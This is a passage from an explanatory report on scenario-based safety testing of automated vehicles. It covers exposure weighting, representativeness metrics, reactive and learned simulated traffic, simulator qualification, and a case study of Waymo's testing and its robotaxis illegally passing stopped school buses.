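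Nobody has yet shown that any of these percentages predicts safety. In their literature review, Zhang and colleagues found no validation of coverage results against the real world. Testers could attempt such a validation by building two scenario collections of equal size, one with high coverage of pairs of conditions and one with high coverage of single conditions only. They could then run the same driving software on both and check which collection revealed more of the failures that later occurred on the road.

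## Whether extracted scenarios represent real traffic

A scenario collection can include every listed category and still give a misleading picture of risk, because coverage is a poor measure of how often each category occurs. Representativeness is how closely the frequencies and parameter values in a collection match those on the road.

### Weighting the results by exposure

Suppose cut-ins make up 30% of a test collection but only 3% of the scenarios that a car meets on the road. The system under test fails 2% of the cut-ins and 0.1% of everything else. Its failure rate in the collection is

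0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 0.67%.

To estimate the rate on the road, the tester replaces each category's share of the collection with its share of real traffic, or exposure:

0.03 × 2% + 0.97 × 0.1% = 0.157%.

The raw result is more than four times too high as an estimate of the rate on real roads. Collecting so many cut-ins is still useful because they make the 2% figure more precise. The correction is the same as in importance sampling, applied to whole categories.

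Unless results are weighted by how often each scenario occurs on the road, a comparison can rank two systems in the wrong order. If cut-ins make up 30% of the collected scenarios but only 3% of those on the road, a system that fails 1% of cut-ins and 0.2% of other scenarios has a failure rate of 0.44% in the collection and 0.224% on the road. It could therefore look better than another system in the collection but do worse on the road.

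The exposure figures are estimates. If cut-ins make up between 2% and 6% of road scenarios, the failure rate is between 0.138% and 0.214%. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes carrying this uncertainty through to the representativeness score, instead of treating sparse recordings as exact. It also mentions a way to check driving data against statistics from outside sources, such as weather services, traffic counters and accident databases.

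Even with the correct exposure for each category, the estimated failure rate can be wrong if the examples within a category are unrepresentative. Suppose half the cut-ins in the collection are tight, and the system fails 4% of the tight ones and none of the others. It then fails 2% of the collected cut-ins. If only 5% of cut-ins on the road are tight, it fails 0.2% of real cut-ins, and its estimated overall failure rate falls to 0.103%. The tester therefore has to compare the speeds, gaps and durations in the collection with those on the road, as well as count categories.

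### TNO's measure of representativeness

*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (De Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to generate new scenarios from recorded ones and to measure how well the generated scenarios match real driving. The recordings came from 63 hours of driving, mostly on motorways, in which twenty people drove the same car along a prescribed route. The group extracted 289 cut-ins and 1,150 scenarios in which the vehicle ahead slows down.

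Each braking scenario begins as 53 numbers: the lead vehicle's acceleration at 50 moments, its initial speed, the time gap to the ego vehicle and the scenario's duration. That is too many for estimating how often each combination occurs. The program therefore uses singular value decomposition, which finds a few basic patterns that reproduce the recordings when added to the average scenario in different amounts:

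scenario ≈ average + c₁ × pattern 1 + c₂ × pattern 2 + … + c_d × pattern d.

With d = 4, the patterns account for 90.4% of the variation, and the four amounts c₁ to c₄ replace the 53 numbers, but this smooths the acceleration curve somewhat.

To generate a new scenario, the program picks a recorded one at random, shifts its four parameters slightly, and converts them back into a speed curve and a gap. The shifts follow a bell curve, and the program sets the curve's width by testing how well the other recordings predict each recording. This technique, called kernel density estimation, preserves the relations between the parameters, so if long braking manoeuvres mostly start at high speed in the recordings, they mostly will in the new scenarios too.

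The group compares generated and real scenarios with the Wasserstein distance, another form of the optimal transport that Graph-DTW uses to match vehicles. It is the average distance that the generated scenarios would have to move to turn into the real ones, with the cheapest possible matching. But copying the recordings would score well on this measure without adding any variety. De Gelder and colleagues therefore hold back a fifth of the recordings as a test set and add a penalty:

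score = D_test + 0.25 × (D_test − D_train),

where D_test is the distance to the held-back recordings and D_train is the distance to those used to generate the scenarios. A lower score is better.

Suppose the training recordings have gaps of 10, 20 and 30 metres, and the test recordings have gaps of 12, 24 and 33. Copying the training gaps gives D_test = (2 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 3 and D_train = 0, for a score of 3.75. Generated gaps of 7, 22 and 31 metres also give D_test = 3, but D_train = 2, so their score is 3.25.

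The experiment had a similar result. Copying the braking scenarios scored 0.967, while generating 10,000 new ones from four patterns scored 0.843. Using more patterns made the score worse. The table compares this method with simpler ones. One of these uses a fixed description in which the lead vehicle's speed follows a sine curve and a car cutting in keeps a constant speed.

| Description of the scenario | How the program models the parameters | Braking | Cut-in |
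|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the data | Kernel density, related | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Patterns from the data | Kernel density, independent | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Patterns from the data | Single bell curve, related | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fixed curves | Kernel density, related | 2.65 | 1.70 |
| Fixed curves | Single bell curve, independent | 4.76 | 1.69 |

The data-driven patterns have an advantage partly because the program chooses them to minimise errors on the same weighted scale that the distance uses. The columns can't be compared with each other, because each cut-in has 103 numbers instead of 53 and the test set held only 58 cut-ins, both of which tend to increase the distance. No threshold score defines when a collection is representative enough.

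The group checked the penalty by treating its own generator as real traffic, so it could draw as many "real" scenarios as it needed. For cut-ins, the correlation between the score and the true distance rose from 0.824 without the penalty to 0.987 with it. This is encouraging, but real traffic may not resemble the generator as closely as this test assumes.

Averaging is a more serious weakness for safety testing. If one braking manoeuvre in a thousand is an emergency stop, at a distance of 10 from all the others, leaving out every emergency stop adds only about 0.01 to the average distance. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to generate emergencies that are missing from the recordings. The held-back scenarios also come from the same car and route as the rest, so a good score doesn't show that the generated scenarios match traffic across a whole country, only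 on that route.

### Whether a simplified scenario gives the same result

Two sets of scenarios can be close on average and still produce different failures. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, point out that an earlier measure for choosing the number of parameters does not account for this. They simulated each of a set of highD scenarios, including 362 cut-ins and 482 cases of hard braking by the vehicle ahead, in its recorded form and in several simplified forms. Four driver models replaced the automated vehicle.

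The recorded gaps would have caused no collisions, so the researchers ran every scenario ten times, with the ego vehicle between 2 seconds and 0.2 seconds behind the other car. They checked whether the simplified scenario failed whenever the recorded one did. The choice of parameters had a significant effect, which varied with the kind of scenario, the driver model and the pass criterion. Parameters modelled on UN Regulation No. 157, which assume that a car cutting in keeps a constant speed, matched the recorded results less closely than other choices did. If the real driver braked after cutting in, that assumption leaves out the most dangerous part of the manoeuvre.

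### What the public datasets leave out

Most researchers rely on a few public datasets, which cover only the places and times chosen for recording. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, notes that the most widely used datasets come mainly from a handful of American and European cities and Singapore. It warns that a model trained on American motorways may behave implausibly in the dense, mixed traffic of South and Southeast Asian cities, or in European towns with many roundabouts. *SinD 2.0* (2026), which presents drone recordings of junctions in several cities, finds similar gaps in the coverage of mixed traffic, signal control and driving cultures.

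These warnings are plausible, but neither source quantifies how much a test result would change. One could compare the Wasserstein distance between cut-ins from two countries with the distance between two random halves of one country's cut-ins. If the distances were about the same, the recordings could reasonably share a test collection.

Filtering adds another bias. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) describes extracting interactions from recordings as a practical way to get enough of them. Such a dataset is useful for training, but the share of interactions in it depends on the filter, so exposure figures have to come from the unfiltered driving.

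*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few independent checks of whether the dataset represents real traffic. The dataset's 103,354 clips, each 20 seconds long, have not changed since 2021, so the robotaxis in them use software from 2021 or earlier. For comparison, the group filmed driverless robotaxis and surrounding traffic from a helicopter in the Phoenix area in January 2023.

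The group found too few short gaps and abrupt decelerations in the Waymo data. In five of 38 Phoenix recordings of a robotaxi stopping behind another vehicle, the sequence of speeds and gaps was very unlikely judging by the Waymo data. Human drivers also seemed slower. When a light turned green, the second car in the queue crossed the line an average of 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older camera study of three American junctions. The sixth car crossed 2.21 seconds after the fifth, compared with 1.86 seconds in the older study.

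Zhang and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled experiment. The recordings differ in year, city and sensors, and the helicopter flew only on sunny days. Software updates could explain why the robotaxis behaved differently, but not why human drivers appeared to set off more slowly. A cautious tester would not rely on this dataset alone to estimate how often tight gaps occur.

### Errors and smoothing in the tracks

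Waymo's software calculates a vehicle's position at each moment from sensor data recorded before and after that moment, which makes the tracks smooth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this smoothing also removes real events such as abrupt braking. Guo and colleagues smoothed Waymo's speeds again before searching for scenarios, assuming that any unevenness was measurement error. For example, if a driver braked at 8 m/s² for half a second, averaging over two seconds would turn this into a gentle 2 m/s².

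Leaving tracks unsmoothed also has a drawback, because measurement errors carry over into the TTC. In the Phoenix recordings, the error in the gap between two vehicles had a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. If a car is 5 metres behind another and closing at 2 m/s, the true TTC is 2.5 seconds, but a 1.5-metre error would change it to 1.75 or 3.25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues could correct for such errors statistically because they had compared 60 distances with the raw video. Waymo doesn't publish error figures, so users of its data can't make the same correction.

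### When other drivers cannot react

Log replay can produce unrealistic traffic even from a perfect recording, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. In the recording, they were reacting to the vehicle that made it. Suppose a car was following 12 metres behind that vehicle at 15 m/s, and the tested vehicle slows to 12 m/s at the same place. The replayed car continues at 15 m/s and hits the tested vehicle four seconds later, although almost any real driver would have slowed down.

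Log replay can also hide faults. If a recorded driver braked to let a human merge, the replayed car brakes at the same moment even if the automated vehicle merges much more aggressively.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) compares log replay with reactive traffic, using four planners in scenes reconstructed from nuScenes. In the reactive version, each car follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to a standard car-following formula. The table shows results from 656 pairs of simulations. A collision counts as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

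| Simulations with a collision | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the planner's fault | 195 (30%) | 9 (1.4%) |
| The planner's fault | 113 (17%) | 139 (21%) |

Nearly all the collisions in the top row of the log-replay column were rear-end, and only 6% of them followed hard braking by the planner. Log replay therefore made the planners look much more dangerous for reasons that had little to do with their driving. The increase in collisions that were the planner's fault was not statistically significant, and the ranking of the four planners did not change.

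A formula that makes simulated cars always brake for the car ahead was bound to remove most rear-end collisions. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. The simulated camera images also become less reliable as the car leaves its recorded path. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened where the researchers considered the images trustworthy, so unreliable images may have caused some of the rest.

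In other comparisons, replacing log replay with reactive traffic changed collision rates in opposite directions. In *Apollo World* (2026), reactive traffic raised the share of ordinary simulations without a collision from 92.32% to 98.94%. In *REINS* (2026), which used highD, it raised the collision rate from 6.12% to 6.94% for one planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for another. A tester therefore can't correct a log-replay result by subtracting a fixed amount.

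### Learned traffic in 2026

Researchers increasingly control simulated traffic with neural networks trained on recordings instead of hand-written rules. This choice can reverse which driver scores higher. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), recorded human driving scored 68.80 out of 100 on a set of hard scenarios with rule-based traffic, while the planner PDM-Closed scored 75.19. With learned traffic, the human driving scored 85.85 and the planner 67.33. Good human driving should score well, so its low score counts against the rule-based traffic. But traffic learned from human recordings may also suit human driving better than a planner's.

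Learned traffic can also be cautious or aggressive. In a set of dense interactions in *Apollo World*, the tested vehicle collided in 2.1% of cases with other drivers at the most conservative setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. A collision rate from such a simulator means little unless the tester also states the setting and shows that real drivers behave that way.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well learned traffic reacts to a vehicle that departs from the recording. In 2,636 nuPlan scenarios, it gave the automated vehicle a different but feasible path, such as a lane change or a turn the recorded driver did not make. Log replay led to a collision in 83% of the scenarios. The benchmark deliberately used paths that would force others to react, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary tests.

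The table gives the average number of road users per scenario that hit the automated vehicle through their own fault.

| Traffic | Simulator also controls the automated vehicle | Automated vehicle takes its own path |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.98 |
| CTG | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| VBD | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| MTR | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| SMART | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| CATK | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| TrajTok | 0.01 | 0.14 |

All six learned simulators did better than log replay, but even the best produced about one such collision for every seven scenarios. As the middle column shows, the usual benchmarks can overrate simulators, because they let the simulator coordinate every vehicle and they reward similarity to the recording. CATK scored better than SMART on realism but reacted slightly worse. Updating the simulator's plans more often generally helped, because it could then take the automated vehicle's movements into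 account sooner.

Fewer collisions do not always make simulated traffic more realistic, however. If the surrounding traffic avoided every crash, an automated vehicle that relies on others to get out of its way would look safer than it is. The benchmark measures whether simulated drivers can respond safely, but it does not measure whether they fail as often as people do. The Michigan group calibrated its traffic to match that human failure rate.

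### Qualifying the simulator: ISO/PAS 34506

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the new simulator standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is dated 7 October 2026. It sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a "virtual test environment", the complete simulation set-up used to evaluate an automated driving system (ISO, 2026). It applies to closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what happens next, and to open-loop tests, in which they do not. At the draft stage, ISO's page mentioned set-ups ranging from software alone to a real vehicle connected to a simulation.

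Highways News reports that the scheme assesses the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use a qualification to support their evidence under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Transport Canada funded the underlying research. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes a related procedure that compares simulated results with physical tests at Transport Canada's test centre.

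Comparing a simulation with a track test can show whether the simulated car stops in the same distance as the real one. It is much less informative about how other road users would respond to the car on a public road, because everyone on a test track is following instructions.

The document does not cover validating individual simulator models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, or evaluating the driving system. A qualified simulator can therefore still run an unrepresentative collection of scenarios. If 30% of them are cut-ins, the simulator may calculate the 0.67% failure rate correctly, but the tester needs exposure data from real roads to get the 0.157% rate.

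## Waymo's scenario tests and the stopped school buses

Waymo relies partly on scenario tests to decide when new software may drive without anyone at the wheel. Its cars have now covered well over 100 million miles, so readers can compare what the company tested with what later went wrong. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of its test programmes in detail. That programme does not cover driving past stopped school buses, the failure that federal investigators have pursued longest.

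### Emergencies that somebody else causes

The collision avoidance tests cover urgent conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. They leave out sensor failures and dangers that the Waymo car itself creates, which the company examines in other ways.

Engineers list the scenarios by combining types of road user, starting positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. They discard combinations that lie outside the ODD and those that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They then compare the list with national crash databases to make sure it includes every known type of crash. Crash reports contain little about the seconds before impact, so the engineers take realistic speeds and accelerations from SHRP2, dashcams and Waymo's own recordings.

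Waymo also adds scenarios based on what it knows about an area. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it compared them with Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where it already operated. Its recordings contained too few conflicts to compare, so it counted the conditions that lead to them. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves off a crossing, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

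Staff act out most of the scenarios on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would be in danger, while a Waymo car records sensor data. Engineers can then alter the other road users' speeds or positions to make the conflict more dangerous. They simulate sensor data for situations too risky or impractical to stage. All the tests run in a simulator and include the object-recognition software, which the Michigan group's test of Autoware bypassed.

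To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do. The track tests use soft targets that the car can hit safely, such as mannequins, so they provide little evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the scenarios.

### An attentive driver as the benchmark

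Waymo compares its software with a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and always looking at the hazard, which is true of no real driver all the time. The model takes longer to respond when the surprising event unfolds more slowly:

response time = a + b × time the event takes to unfold,

where a and b come from recordings of human drivers. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.6, the model responds after 0.7 seconds to a pedestrian who darts out in half a second, and after 1.6 seconds to a car that takes two seconds to pull across. A lower a makes the benchmark stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

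The model driver is a demanding benchmark for avoiding collisions. Waymo tests it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the person who had to respond.

The scenarios fall into 35 safety groups, according to the type of conflict and the other road user. To pass, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model in each group. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for those with a child on foot, and 10% for those with other pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The software must also meet both conditions for all vehicle conflicts together and for all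 pedestrian and cyclist conflicts together. The table uses invented collision counts.

| Safety group | Model driver's collisions | Waymo's collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crosses from a side road | 60 | 35 | Pass |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 40 | 46 | Fail |
| Total | 100 | 81 | Better overall, but still a fail |

The grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with pedestrians, but good results can still hide poor ones within a group. For example, the software could hit every scooter rider and still pass if it did well enough with people on foot.

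The software met the standard for San Francisco and Phoenix in a test of more than 13,000 scenarios. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the collision counts, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly it passed. Even the counts would not give a crash rate, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. It also limits the number of scenarios that the model driver handles easily or could never avoid crashing in, since these would not distinguish good driving from bad.

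Waymo also checked the collection for gaps by reviewing 419 simulated collisions, based on moments in road testing when a human test driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. Although the collection already drew on years of testing, it did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not included. This check is more useful than a coverage percentage based on a fixed list because the events came from road testing. The engineers added scenarios for the missing events, but the paper does not report a second check afterward.

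### From Atlanta to Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped. According to The Verge Today, NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, and almost half the victims were pedestrians under 18.

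On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along its other side past the stop arm. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025) reports that Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

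The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. Drivers had not reported any Waymos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the video showed repeated violations. The district had documented 19 by late November. In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, according to the district's letter in Government Technology.

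The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether the company would comply (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

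Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

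Waymo noticed an increase in such incidents in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo linked the defect to 12 traffic citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions.

In its letter, the district counted five violations after an assurance from Waymo on 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These violations are weak evidence against the fix because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later incidents are harder to attribute to that delay. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the district's total at 24 by mid-January 2026, including one from 12 January. Atlanta's schools had recorded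 nine since May 2025, while the Los Angeles district had no documented cases, according to Education Week (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot penalise companies, opened its own investigation on 23 January. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident of 12 January. An empty Waymo approached a bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

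The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the earliest.

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix was complete. NHTSA kept the total confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the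 Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the new query. If incidents had continued at a constant rate, apart from a ten-week summer break, about four-fifths of them would have come after the fix. The public record doesn't include the actual share, but 55% would suggest a considerable improvement, and 90% would suggest that things got worse.

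### What kind of gap it was

A stopped school bus is a known scenario. State law describes it, and it is much more ordinary than most of the events in Waymo's long-tail dataset. Ramdhan and colleagues point out that track data usually don't record whether the stop arm is out, but developers don't need recordings to identify this scenario. Waymo had clearly considered it, since its software already had rules for yielding to stopped school buses.

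Waymo may still have lacked a test for this situation. The collision avoidance programme tests responses to surprising behaviour, but everyone should expect a school bus to stop to let children off. A test for this would belong with the checks of basic driving skills that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions. Whether Waymo had a test that required a car to stay stopped until the bus's arm folded back is not public. NHTSA asked for all of Waymo's relevant tests and simulations, along with their pass criteria, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

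A test with the wrong pass criterion would also have missed the fault. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone passes under the collision avoidance rules, because there is no collision or serious injury event. This scenario needs a criterion based on traffic law, such as "remain stationary while the stop arm is out". The recall filing makes this explanation plausible, because the software chose wrongly between two reasonable aims, staying put and not blocking the bus. But there is no evidence that Waymo judged its cars' behaviour around school buses by counting collisions.

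There is somewhat better evidence that the tests had too few variants. Waymo validated the August release before deploying it, so any school-bus tests it ran either did not trigger the mistaken prediction or did not count the result as a failure. One simulated bus on a straight road might never make the car conclude that it was in the way. Afterwards, Waymo worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to its statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. It would have had little reason to do so if its existing data had been varied enough. A simple test would also omit the Atlanta car's approach from the side, where it reportedly could not see the signals.

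Comparing each release with the previous one is meant to catch this kind of fault. Kusano and colleagues describe a comparison in which a new version had more simulated collisions with pedestrians in one safety group. Engineers traced the change to earlier and harder braking, judged the new behaviour more cautious, and released the software because it still met the standard. The same procedure could have revealed a change in behaviour around school buses, but only if the tests included buses that triggered the change.

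The August release also can't explain all the violations. Atlanta's count of nine begins in May 2025, months before that release, although the published total doesn't show how many happened that early. Waymo's filing refers to "increased rates" of passing school buses in the autumn, which implies that some of its cars had done so before. There was probably more than one fault, and correcting the rule about blocking priority vehicles would have fixed only one.

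The record most clearly supports this last explanation, that the fix did not cover all the ways a car could pass a bus. The best evidence is the incident of 12 January, when the car stopped, as the corrected software should have made it do, and then drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A simulation of the driving software alone might have missed this failure, especially if it assumed that remote assistants answer correctly. To catch it, a test would have to include the assistant, the images on the assistant's screen and the time available to reply. It should also check what the car does when the answer conflicts with what the car's cameras show.

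One incident can't show how many of the others involved remote assistants. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA is still examining the later incidents. The evidence so far suggests that Waymo knew of the scenario but did not fully test how its software and remote assistants would handle it.

Two recalls in November 2026 raise similar questions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. One was issued because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and the other because cars entered closed motorway lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Police signals and closed lanes are as easy to list as scenarios as stopped school buses are. Waymo had already issued a recall earlier in the year because its cars could drive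 into closed motorway construction zones, and NHTSA noted then that the company was restricting motorway driving until it had a remedy. After the new incidents, Waymo stopped using motorways again, which removes the scenario from the ODD but does not fix how the cars handle it.

### Fewer crashes and a failed scenario

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers repeats. In its statement to FOX 7 Austin, the company also claimed 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, or about 92% fewer. These benchmarks represent actual drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they are easier to beat than the attentive driver model in the collision avoidance tests. Still, a difference this large would mean many fewer injuries if it holds for the same roads and conditions.

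The school-bus incidents hardly affect such a figure. None of them involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), so they add nothing to a count of crashes. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 5, the reduction would be 95%. If Waymo's cars also passed 50 stopped buses, each time with a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a child, the expected number of serious crashes would rise from 5 to 5.05, and the reduction would still round to 95%.

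Crash statistics would take far too long to reveal the danger. The 61 deaths since 2000 happened over 24 years in which Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles a year, or about one such death per 1.2 trillion miles. At two million miles a week, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers in this respect would take more than 11,000 years on average to cause one. Judging safety from crashes takes even more miles for a single scenario than for driving as a whole, which is why violations without a crash are valuable evidence.

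Waymo's cars may also be better than people around school buses, as the company maintains. The Austin district reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But these counts alone can't show who drives better, because human drivers also make up the vast majority of the traffic. Committing 24 of 6,000 violations, or 0.4%, would make Waymo's cars better than people if they accounted for 1% of encounters with stopped buses, but worse if they accounted for 0.1%.

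Even at equal rates, human and software errors would differ, because a faulty software release can spread the same mistake to thousands of cars within weeks, while one driver's mistake does not make others pass a bus. An update can also correct all the cars within weeks if engineers have found the right cause. To calculate the failure rate before and after an update, they need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered as well as how many they passed. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle.
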